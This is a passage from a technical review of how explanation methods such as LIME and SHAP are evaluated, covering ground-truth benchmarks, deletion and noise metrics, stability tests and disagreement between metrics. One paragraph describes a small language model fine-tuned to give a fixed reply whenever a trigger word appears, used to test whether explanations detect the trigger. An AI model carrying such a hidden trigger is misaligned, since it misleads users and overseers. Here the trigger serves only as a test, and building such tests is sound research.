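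Rahnama and colleagues also compared explanations with the true importance scores of white-box models. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), they tested LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance on 20 datasets. They recommend this kind of test as a first check on a new method, and say other kinds of evaluation can then supplement it.

### When the model doesn't use the right features

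Taking the right answer from the data instead of the model is risky. Liu and colleagues released XAI-Bench in 2021 and used it to test LIME, SHAP and MAPLE. It contains synthetic tables drawn from common statistical distributions, and its ground-truth explanations come from those distributions.

In a 2021 paper on graph neural networks, Faber and colleagues objected to such tests because a model may not use the features that determine the labels. Suppose the labels in a dataset depend only on a patient's age, but retirement status predicts them almost as well. A model could use retirement status, ignore age and still be accurate. An explanation that attributed the predictions entirely to retirement status would then describe the model correctly, but the benchmark would count it as wrong. This problem gets worse as the rule that generates the labels becomes more complicated.

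A related disagreement concerns suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but still help a model predict it. For example, if one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second records only the same noise, a model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. Wilming (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and other methods on such linear data, and counted a feature as important only if it was associated with the target. By that standard, the second sensor is unimportant. But the model uses it, so a faithful explanation should give it a negative coefficient. The test is useful to someone who wants to learn about the data, but it does not measure faithfulness to the model.

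### OpenXAI

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) tried to answer Faber's objection by designing data that would force an accurate model to use the right features. OpenXAI is a public benchmark for tabular data, with seven real datasets and one synthetic one. For each dataset, it supplies a trained logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers. It includes six explanation methods and a baseline that assigns random scores.

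The synthetic data contain 20 features and ten clusters of points. Within each cluster, the features are normally distributed and independent, so none can serve as a proxy for another, as retirement can for age. For each cluster, the program randomly selects about a quarter of the features and gives each a random weight between −1 and 1. The labels in that cluster depend only on those features. The clusters are far apart, so it should be clear which weights apply to each point.

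Agarwal, Ley and colleagues prove that the most accurate possible model for such data uses the right features in each cluster. But a trained model may fall short of that. Their logistic regression classified 82% of the test points correctly, and their network 90%. A logistic regression also has only one coefficient per feature, so it cannot rely on different features in different clusters. The clusters are also closer together than the proof assumes. With the published settings, two points from the same cluster are typically 6.3 units apart, and two from different clusters 10.6.

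Faber's objection doesn't apply to the published agreement scores, which are computed only for the logistic regressions. Each model's own coefficients serve as the ground truth, so it doesn't matter which features generated the labels.

OpenXAI compares the top K features in an explanation with the top K in the ground truth. Suppose the top three in the ground truth are age (positive), blood oxygen (negative) and pulse (positive), and an explanation lists age (positive), pulse (positive) and blood oxygen (positive).

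- Feature agreement is the share of top features that the lists have in common, here 3/3.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, here 1/3.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign, here 2/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires both, here 1/3.

The reported scores combine the results for every possible K. Two other measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of all the features. The table gives results for up to 1,000 test instances per dataset.

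| Dataset | LIME, feature agreement | LIME, rank agreement | LIME, rank correlation | SHAP, feature agreement | Random scores, feature agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.822 | 0.433 | 0.973 | 0.544 | 0.155 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.946 | 0.195 | 0.149 |
| Adult income | 0.924 | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.363 | 0.188 |
| German credit | 0.971 | 0.837 | 0.995 | 0.172 | 0.129 |
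| Compas | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.311 | 0.209 |
| Diabetes | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| Heart disease | 0.971 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.475 | 0.168 |

LIME's sign agreement equals its feature agreement on all seven datasets, so it almost never gave a correctly selected feature the wrong sign. Its rank agreement is lower. On the synthetic data, LIME put fewer than half of the features in exactly the right position, but its rank correlation of 0.973 means that most were close to it.

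SHAP did little better than random scores on several datasets, although it was nearly perfect in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests. Both benchmarks include the Compas and home-equity data. They use different models, but the results more likely differ because the benchmarks define the right answer differently. SHAP's scores depend on how far each feature's value is from its mean, so its ranking changes from person to person, while the coefficients used as the right answer stay the same.

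This definition also guarantees that plain gradients get perfect scores, apart from rounding errors. The gradient of a logistic regression's predicted probability is the model's coefficients multiplied by a positive number, so the order and signs of its entries are always right. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues ran LIME without bins and drew the samples around the instance, so it approximated the gradient too. Its high scores show that this version recovers the slopes of a smooth, nearly linear model, but they are not evidence about default LIME, whose coefficients for a linear model also depend on the bins.

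### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks avoid some of these problems. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so they know exactly what each network computes. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. For most of the networks, the ground truth is the change in output when a feature's value is set to zero. The table gives the mean squared error for several methods on six of these networks. Shapley sampling is another way to estimate Shapley values. The table includes two versions of LIME, one with the lasso penalty and one with no penalty.

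| Behaviour of the network | LIME, no penalty | LIME, lasso | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.179 | 0.092 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.175 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| A value of zero carries information | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
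| Logical AND | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Logical OR | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

LIME was almost exactly right about the weighted sum but made errors when features interacted. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods with linear surrogates, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, do poorly on non-linear models. That can't explain Kernel SHAP's results on the logical functions. Kernel SHAP estimates the same values as Shapley sampling, but its error on those functions was about 35 times as large, so the difference must come from how accurately each method estimates those values.

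The same may be true of LIME on the network with cancelling features. Suppose one feature would add 3 to the output but a second feature cancels it. The benchmark gives the first feature a score of 3 and the second −3, because it removes the second feature first. Shapley values average over both orders and give 1.5 and −1.5, as does LIME's limit explanation if all samples have equal weight. Integrated gradients gives both features zero, because the gradients in this network vanish. The squared error for Shapley values should therefore be about a quarter of that for integrated gradients, which roughly matches the table (0.055 and 0.175). LIME's error of 0.179 is much larger than expected from its limit explanation, so much of it is probably sampling noise.

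Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to reply with one fixed word whenever a prompt contained "Bumfuzzle". A good explanation of that reply should credit the trigger word. Removing one token at a time scored a perfect 1.000, Shapley sampling 0.669, LIME 0.367 and Kernel SHAP 0.135. On another version that kept more of the model's general abilities, no method scored above 0.08. The right answer is less certain in this test because the researchers trained the behaviour into the model instead of setting the weights by hand.

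Researchers still disagree about the right answer even for linear data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) defines it by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean and ignoring the sign. This is close to SHAP's definition and the opposite of OpenXAI's. But Faber's objection applies, because the coefficients come from the rule that generated the labels, while the explanations describe a trained network.

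In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) measure how a trained model's output changes when its input changes, so their ground truth describes the model itself. For tabular data, they trained a network on three features, each with 101 possible values from 0 to 1. The right answer for a feature is the change in the network's output when that feature's value drops by 0.01. Their similarity score adds up the overlap between the true and estimated importance of each feature, and a perfect match scores 1.

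LIME scored 0.560, the lowest of the six methods, while the plain gradient scored 0.980. A drop of 0.01 is so small that the ground truth is almost the same as the gradient. LIME's settings instead hide a feature by setting it to zero, which leaves only eight distinct inputs for a model with three features. Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT also compare the instance with a baseline of zero, and they scored between 0.60 and 0.64. The gap between these four methods and the gradient probably reflects the size of the change each one measures, so LIME's last place is weak evidence that it describes the model badly.

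The same team also tested images and time series. The images were silhouettes of artificial birds, and the right answer for each body part was the change in the network's output when they removed it. They included birds with missing parts in the training data so that the network would be familiar with such images. LIME had the lowest similarity score of six methods (0.293, against 0.380 for the best) but came first on the other two measures. On one of these, which measures how well a method separates important areas from randomly chosen ones, LIME scored 0.932, while random guessing would score 0.5. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's patches separate the bird from the background, but LIME doesn't assign the right importance to each part. For time series made from the birds' outlines, LIME came second of five methods on all three measures.

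### Which version of LIME did they test?

None of the four benchmarks with detailed LIME scores used the default settings for tabular data. The table lists the settings they used. Captum is a library of explanation methods for neural networks.

| Source | Implementation of LIME | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Carmichael and Scheirer | Original package | 5,000 samples, no bins, all features kept |
| Agarwal, Ley and colleagues | Original package | 1,000 samples around the instance, no bins, bandwidth 0.75 |
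| Lee and colleagues | Captum | Linear regression with no penalty, or lasso |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, tabular data and images | Original package | 1,500 samples, hidden features set to zero, cosine distance, bandwidth 0.25 |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, time series | Original package | 5,000 samples from a normal distribution, no bins |

Researchers have good reasons to leave out the bins. A coefficient for "age between 63 and 75" is hard to compare with a gradient or a contribution, and setting hidden features to zero lets researchers run LIME and SHAP in the same way. But the theorems for tabular data mostly concern LIME with bins. The problems they predict, such as a coefficient of zero throughout a middle bin or a coefficient that changes sign at age 63, could not have affected any of these scores.

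## What do tests without a known right answer measure?

For most models in use, nobody knows the correct explanation of a prediction. Researchers can still change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies, or check whether the explanation stays the same when it should. LIME scores better than SHAP on some of these tests and worse on others, often because metrics with similar names measure different things.

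### Deleting features in order

Suppose a pneumonia model starts from a risk of 0.1 and adds 0.4 for low blood oxygen, 0.2 for being over 63 and 0.1 for a fast pulse. A patient with all three has a predicted risk of 0.8. To test an explanation of this prediction, we replace the features with normal values, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and record the prediction after each step.

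| Ranking in the explanation | Start | One replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, age, pulse | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| Pulse, age, oxygen | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.275 |

Each row gives the points of a deletion curve. The better the ranking, the faster the curve falls. The last column is a common summary, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

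AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k (f(ξ) − f(ξ_k)),

where ξ_k is the instance with its top k features replaced and k runs from 0 to L. An insertion curve works the other way round, restoring features to an empty input.

Two other metrics use a fixed number of top features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when we delete those features, and sufficiency is the drop when we delete everything else. If the explanation selects only oxygen, comprehensiveness is 0.4 (higher is better) and sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 (lower is better).

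These metrics depend only on the ranking of the features. An explanation with coefficients of 0.9, 0.02 and 0.01 gets the same scores as one with the correct values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Infidelity takes the size of the coefficients into account. It is the average squared difference between the change in the model's output that the coefficients predict and the actual change. If we delete one feature at a time, infidelity is 0 for the correct coefficients and about 0.1 for the incorrect ones.

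### Adding noise instead

The OpenXAI benchmark adds random noise to features instead of deleting them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is

PGI_k = E|f(ξ) − f(ξ′)|,

where ξ′ is the instance with noise added to its top k features. The gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the same formula but adds the noise to all the other features. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. OpenXAI combines the results for every k.

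The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1, which is seven years if the patients' ages run from 20 to 90. For a 70-year-old, the noise brings the age below 63 in about 16% of draws, and each of those draws lowers the risk by 0.2, so the gap for age is about 0.03. If the patient's oxygen is so low that the noise never lifts it to normal, the gap for oxygen is zero. This measure then ranks age above oxygen, the opposite of the order deletion gives.

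The table shows PGI for OpenXAI's neural networks on its seven real datasets.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.030 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.042 |
| Adult income | 0.230 | 0.068 | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.069 |
| Compas | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.035 |
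| Give Me Some Credit | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Diabetes | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.034 |
| Heart disease | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.089 | 0.085 | 0.047 |

LIME scores within 0.001 of the plain gradient on every dataset and ahead of SHAP on six of the seven. Much of this follows from the test's design. Noise of equal size on every feature mainly shows how steeply the output changes with each feature, which is what a gradient measures. Agarwal and colleagues also drew LIME's samples with the same standard deviation as the noise in the test.

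SHAP is at the same disadvantage here as in OpenXAI's agreement scores, because it doesn't measure slopes. Gradient × input, which multiplies the slope by the feature's value, scored almost the same as SHAP on the income data (0.071). SHAP's low scores are therefore weak evidence that it misdescribes these networks.

PGI also misses some errors in the ranking. On the logistic regression for home-equity loans, LIME's rank agreement with the model's coefficients was only 0.682, yet its PGI equalled that of the plain gradient, which had the order exactly right. On the income data, LIME's PGI was slightly higher than the gradient's (0.126 against 0.124), although the gradient's agreement with the coefficients was nearly perfect.

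### Retraining after removal

Deleting features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a patient with normal oxygen and every other sign of respiratory failure. The prediction may then change because the input is strange, whether or not the deleted feature mattered. Adding noise can cause the same problem if the noise is large or the features are strongly correlated.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because features are missing from both sets, the test inputs resemble the new model's training data.

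ROAR tests a retrained model, but the explanations describe the original one. Suppose the original model uses age and ignores retirement status, which carries nearly the same information. An explanation that ranks age first is right. When we delete age and retrain, the new model can use retirement status instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the explanation looks wrong. ROAR also requires retraining for every explanation method and every number of deleted features. It scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't check a single explanation.

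### Relative stability

OpenXAI measures input stability by comparing the relative change in an explanation with the relative change in the input. If e(x) is the explanation of input x, relative input stability is

RIS = max (‖e(ξ) − e(x′)‖ / ‖e(ξ)‖) ÷ (‖ξ − x′‖ / ‖ξ‖),

where the maximum runs over nearby inputs x′ that the model puts in the same class. Relative output stability (ROS) divides by the relative change in the model's output instead. If the explanation changes by 20%, the input by 2% and the output by 10%, RIS is 10 and ROS is 2. Lower is better for both. ROS makes allowance for a model whose output changes quickly, because the explanation of such a model should change too.

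The table gives the natural logarithm of RIS for the neural networks on six of the real datasets.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Plain gradient | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.77 | 11.80 | 3.18 | 12.84 |
| Adult income | 10.83 | 13.31 | 5.73 | 12.95 |
| Compas | 15.23 | 10.55 | 4.68 | 13.11 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9.77 | 9.94 | 4.44 | 11.47 |
| Diabetes | 10.83 | 10.31 | 4.37 | 11.86 |
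| Heart disease | 26.56 | 16.77 | 5.06 | 11.76 |

LIME and SHAP look almost as unstable as random scores, and sometimes more so. But sampling noise inflates their measured instability, as it did in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's test. The effect is far larger here because the nearby inputs differ from the original by noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00001. Suppose two runs on the same patient differ by 0.04, as in the earlier estimate for ten features, the coefficient vector has length 0.2, and the scaled input has length 2. The difference between runs alone then gives an RIS of about 12,600, with a logarithm of 9.4.

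SmoothGrad's scores support this reading. For a logistic regression, SmoothGrad's averaged gradient changes at least as smoothly as the plain gradient. Yet on the home-equity data SmoothGrad scored 10.00, close to LIME's 9.86 and SHAP's 9.68, while the plain gradient scored 2.75. The difference must come from SmoothGrad's random sampling. OpenXAI's settings list a fixed random seed, but these scores suggest that the random draws still differed from one explanation to the next. For LIME, the metric therefore mostly measures how much explanations vary between runs.

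LIME's score of 26.56 on the heart data is too high for ordinary sampling noise to explain. The formula divides by the length of the original explanation, so a score that high requires a length close to zero. A network that is very confident about a patient can produce such an explanation, and a few of these patients may account for most of the average.

### Testing sets of equally accurate models

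Software engineers often have to test programs without knowing the correct output. In metamorphic testing, they check relations that should hold between several outputs. For example, a route planner should report the same distance for a walk when the start and destination are swapped. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this idea to LIME and SHAP.

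They trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine quality. They kept every model whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. Such a group is called a Rashomon set. For 50 test inputs, they shifted each feature by the same amount and compared the change in the prediction with the feature's score.

| Test | Houses, LIME | Houses, SHAP | Wine, LIME | Wine, SHAP |
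|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between features' scores and their effects | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.313 | 0.290 |
| Top feature fails to have more effect than bottom feature | 6% | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| Low-scored features whose shift still has a noticeable effect | 30% | 33% | 26% | 28% |
| Top two features' effects are out of proportion to their scores | 33% | 51% | 69% | 70% |

Random scores would have a rank correlation near zero, so both methods' scores contain information about these models. Both methods do much worse on wine, which Spieker and colleagues attribute to the 11 correlated chemical features. LIME does slightly better on most measures, but equal-sized shifts again favor a method that reports slopes. Spieker and colleagues don't say whether they left LIME's binning on, and they note that their results are sensitive to the size of the shift.

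They also compared explanations across models. If an explanation method gives two models different top features, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. SHAP gave different top features to about 10% of the pairs of models on houses and 12% on wine, and most of those pairs failed the test (76% on houses and 66% on wine). LIME gave different top features to only 3% of pairs on houses and fewer than 1% on wine.

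LIME's agreement across the 27 wine models is hard to interpret. One feature may dominate all the models, in which case LIME is right and SHAP's differences are mostly spurious, or LIME's linear fit may smooth away real differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues leave the question open and warn users not to take LIME's agreement as proof that the models work the same way.

### Is LIME more or less stable than SHAP?

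Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, found LIME much more stable than Kernel SHAP. They used 32 datasets and three kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. They also tested feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in the output. For each dataset, they explained up to five inputs per class that all three models got right and up to five per class that all three got wrong.

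Their faithfulness score, from −1 to 1, measures how well the features' scores match the changes in the prediction when features are altered. Average sensitivity is the mean change in the explanation over 20 slightly altered copies of the input. Selectivity is a version of the deletion curve. The table shows averages for models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) between 90% and 95%, on inputs that all models got right. Pereira and colleagues print faithfulness with the sign reversed, so the sign is switched back in the table.

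| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.824 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.181 | 1.362 | 0.641 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.530 |

LIME's faithfulness was the most variable of the three, with a standard deviation of 0.33 and group averages from −0.10 to 0.50. Pereira and colleagues suspect the cause is the bandwidth, which they set to 0.1.

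The settings may also partly explain LIME's low sensitivity. Both LIME and Kernel SHAP used only 200 samples, while the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. With so few samples, the coefficients are very noisy. LIME's ridge penalty shrinks noisy coefficients towards zero, whereas Kernel SHAP normally has no penalty. Shrinkage could make LIME both steadier and less faithful, which is the pattern in the table.

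In this group, LIME's *maximum* sensitivity (0.172) is below its average (0.181), which is impossible if both figures use the same altered inputs and scale, so the exact values also need some caution.

Other recent studies find SHAP more stable, but they don't all measure the same thing. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) explained models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. They added noise ten times to each of 30 test inputs and scored the similarity of the explanations from 0 to 1.

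| Source | What changes | LIME | SHAP | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | only the random draws | 2.5 to 4.6 times SHAP's variation | | SHAP |
| Conti and colleagues | only the random draws | | at least as stable on most instances | SHAP |
| Ralinirina and colleagues, random forest | the input | 0.700 | 0.902 | SHAP |
| Ralinirina and colleagues, boosted trees | the input | 0.658 | 0.978 | SHAP |
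| Ralinirina and colleagues, neural network | the input | 0.738 | 0.694 | LIME |
| Pereira and colleagues | the input | 0.181 (lower is better) | 1.362 | LIME |
| Patel | the precision of a feature | | 3.0 to 14.1 times LIME's response | LIME |

The first two rows measure run-to-run stability. The next four measure input stability, but sampling noise affects them too. For the tree models, Ralinirina and colleagues used TreeSHAP, which calculates its scores from the trees' structure without random sampling. For the neural network they had to use Kernel SHAP, which does sample, and SHAP's advantage disappeared. They think sampling is the likely reason. TreeSHAP's near-perfect score on the boosted trees may also be partly due to inputs for which it gave every feature a score of zero.

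In the test in the last row, Patel replaced exact ages with coarser values and measured how much the explanations changed. SHAP's explanations changed more than LIME's, perhaps because of SHAP's completeness, which requires any change in the prediction to appear in some feature's score. LIME's intercept can absorb such a change and leave the coefficients unchanged.

*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) compared LIME and SHAP with DeepLIFT, a method that works through a network's internal layers. On the same neural network, LIME and SHAP both had average robustness scores below 0.5, the threshold for high instability, and well below DeepLIFT's. LIME's stability also varies with the type of model. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), its stability score on the German credit data was 0.791 for a random forest and 0.636 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model.

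### Can we trust the metrics?

Tests without a known right answer can favor explanation methods that resemble the test. In Pereira and colleagues' study, feature ablation had high faithfulness correlations, often between 0.98 and 1.00. Feature ablation replaces a feature and records the change in the prediction, and the faithfulness metric does nearly the same thing. Pereira and colleagues say this overlap can raise the correlation considerably. Ablation had almost no advantage on selectivity, which replaces features cumulatively. LIME has a similar advantage in OpenXAI, where the explanation and the test use the same kind of noise.

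A metric can also be misread. Ralinirina and colleagues define fidelity as

1 − |f(ξ) − f(ξ_k)| / |f(ξ)|,

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. This equals 1 when masking the top k features leaves the prediction *unchanged*, yet they interpret values near 1 as showing that those features matter. For their neural network, masking the top three features gave a fidelity of 0.984 for LIME and 0.839 for SHAP. By the formula, masking LIME's three features changed the prediction by about 2% on average, and masking SHAP's changed it by about 16%. The scores fall as more features are masked, which fits the formula and not the interpretation. They then average fidelity with robustness into a "Trust Score", which puts LIME ahead of SHAP on this network (0.812 against 0.729), so that ranking is unreliable.

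*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes how several groups have tested the metrics themselves. Tomsett and colleagues used reliability tests from psychology and found that metrics for image explanations do not all measure the same kind of fidelity. Chan and colleagues compared metrics by how often they prefer faithful explanations to random ones. Miró-Nicolau and two co-authors concluded in 2025 that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

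Even a reliable metric may not predict whether explanations help people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Standard measures of faithfulness and sparsity poorly predicted how clear the reviewers found an explanation. None of the versions made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the reviewers more confident. The study did not include LIME, but it used the same kinds of deletion and sensitivity metrics that researchers apply to LIME.

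### When explainers disagree

Users often meet a simpler form of the problem when two methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. The interviewees had no principled way to decide which explanation to use. Krishna and colleagues then measured agreement on real data, using measures that OpenXAI later adopted, and found that methods often disagreed across several kinds of model and data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlations in their tests were below 0.5.

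Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as the four correct scores for age showed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of what they are measuring. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing what each one calculates.

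### What is an explanation supposed to claim?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that metrics disagree because the general idea of faithfulness is incomplete. An explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a list of features and scores does not specify which behaviour it describes. In their example, a model with four yes-or-no features gives an instance a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

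| Feature scores in the explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric ranks a different explanation first, and none of these rankings is wrong. The first explanation correctly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. The second identifies the pair of features that best supports the score on its own, and the third identifies the pair whose joint removal lowers the score the most.

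To show where such differences come from, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in a common form with three parts:

- which altered inputs to compare with the instance,
- what counts as a favourable response from the model,
- how to combine the responses into one score.

They conclude that no choice of these parts suits every purpose, so anyone who reports a faithfulness score should justify the choices for their particular use.

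Their main example is credit. A US lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the record of credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record for mistakes.

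Removing one factor at a time would reveal this mistake, but it fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both. Removing one then changes nothing, so the test attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose single removals as a general replacement. They think the purpose of the notice favours comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the applicant needs to know what fell short.

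A lender that has settled these questions can run the test on its own decision model, using its own applicants and the exact version of LIME it uses. It doesn't need a formula for the model or a ground-truth explanation. If deleting LIME's top three features changes the prediction no more than deleting three random ones does, the lender has good reason not to send that list to an applicant.

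## Why can a theorem and a benchmark disagree about the same explanation?

A theorem usually identifies what LIME's coefficients converge to, while a benchmark measures how close they come to an answer chosen as correct, so both can be accurate even when one seems to support an explanation and the other to reject it. They also often apply to different versions of LIME, sample sizes and models.

### One explanation, two results

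Take the model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, with training data spread evenly between −10 and 10 on both features. The instance is (2.5, 7.5). With LIME's default of four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. For a linear model, LIME's limit multiplies each of the model's coefficients by the gap between the mean of the instance's bin and the average of the other bins' means:

- for x₁, 3 × (2.5 − (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3) = 3 × 10/3 = 10;
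- for x₂, 2 × (7.5 − (−7.5 − 2.5 + 2.5)/3) = 2 × 10 = 20.

SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the distance between the feature's value and its mean, which is zero here. The table also shows what happens when x₁ moves to −2.5.

| | Instance (2.5, 7.5) | Instance (−2.5, 7.5) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's limit | (10, 20) | (−10, 20) |
| The model's coefficients | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| SHAP values | (7.5, 15) | (−7.5, 15) |

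The theorem predicts LIME's numbers exactly, but whether a benchmark scores LIME's ranking for the first instance as correct depends on what it compares the ranking with. LIME puts x₂ first, which agrees with the SHAP values but not with the model's coefficients.

The result also depends on the metric. LIME's values for the first instance are exactly 4/3 of SHAP's, because LIME compares the instance's bin with the other three bins, while SHAP compares the instance with an average over all four. The cosine distance between the two sets of values is therefore zero, a perfect score, but the mean squared error is 15.6, which looks poor.

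For the second instance, LIME also fails a sign test against the coefficients, since −10 and 3 have opposite signs. The negative sign is correct if it means that x₁ = −2.5 gives a lower output than other values of x₁ do on average, but wrong if the user takes it to mean that raising x₁ would lower the output. The benchmark has detected a real difference, but it is an error only under the second reading.

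### Which quantity counts as correct?

Carmichael and Scheirer object to earlier studies that used the coefficients of a linear regression as the right answer for LIME and SHAP. They prefer contributions, which for this model are each coefficient times the feature's value, or (7.5, 15). Their objection is convincing for SHAP, whose scores are contributions by design. For LIME, it depends on whether the features are binned. Without bins, LIME estimates slopes, which for a linear model are its coefficients.

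Even then, the units have to match. Without bins, LIME first rescales each feature to standard deviations from its mean, so Carmichael and Scheirer divide each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation. In the example, both standard deviations are 5.77, and LIME's raw output of (17.3, 11.5) becomes (3, 2). If x₂'s standard deviation were doubled, the raw output would be (17.3, 23.1), and a benchmark that skipped the conversion would show a ranking error caused only by the units.

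Carmichael and Scheirer then multiply the converted coefficients by the feature values, which gives the correct contributions of (7.5, 15). Doing the same to default LIME's output would give (25, 150), which has no useful meaning because a binned coefficient is already a comparison between groups of inputs, not a slope. The same conversion can therefore make one version of LIME comparable with the ground truth and make the comparison invalid for another.

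They also distinguish three sources of ground truth:

- Annotation checks use features that people consider important.
- Controlled data checks use features that determine the labels in a designed dataset.
- White-box checks use a model whose workings are known.

Only a white-box check, which compares an explanation with the model's known workings, can directly contradict a theorem on what LIME reveals about a model. In the other two kinds of evaluation, LIME may describe the model correctly and still score badly because the model relies on unexpected features.

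### Which version of LIME?

Programs called LIME can return different explanations of the same prediction, even with unlimited samples. The table gives four results for the instance (2.5, 7.5).

| Version | What each coefficient measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original package, default bins | the instance's bin against the other bins | (10, 20) |
| Original package, no bins, original units | the effect of adding 1 to the feature | (3, 2) |
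| Captum, no penalty | the feature's value against zero | (7.5, 15) |
| Captum, no penalty, features rescaled to 0–1 | the feature's value against its lowest value | (37.5, 35) |

Captum either keeps a feature's value or replaces it with a baseline, which is zero unless the user chooses another. Zero is the average in the original data but the minimum after rescaling. In the last two rows, the same method applied to the same prediction ranks the features in opposite orders.

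This affects SHAP as well. The OpenXAI benchmark rescales its features to run from 0 to 1 and takes Kernel SHAP from Captum, and its published settings list no other baseline, so its SHAP scores probably measure distance from each feature's lowest value, not from its mean. Consistent with this, SHAP's feature agreement on the logistic regression for home-equity loans was 0.195, close to the 0.205 for gradient × input, which measures exactly that distance for a linear model.

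Captum's other defaults also differ from the original package's. Its lasso penalty shrinks every coefficient by about 0.04 and sets anything smaller to zero. This hardly matters for coefficients of 7.5 and 15, but when the model outputs a probability, a real effect of 0.03 disappears. Captum's code also draws only 25 samples by default, although its documentation lists 50. If the surrogate typically misses the model's output by 0.3, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.12 before any shrinkage. In the earlier estimate for the pneumonia model, LIME's 5,000 samples gave an error of 0.01.

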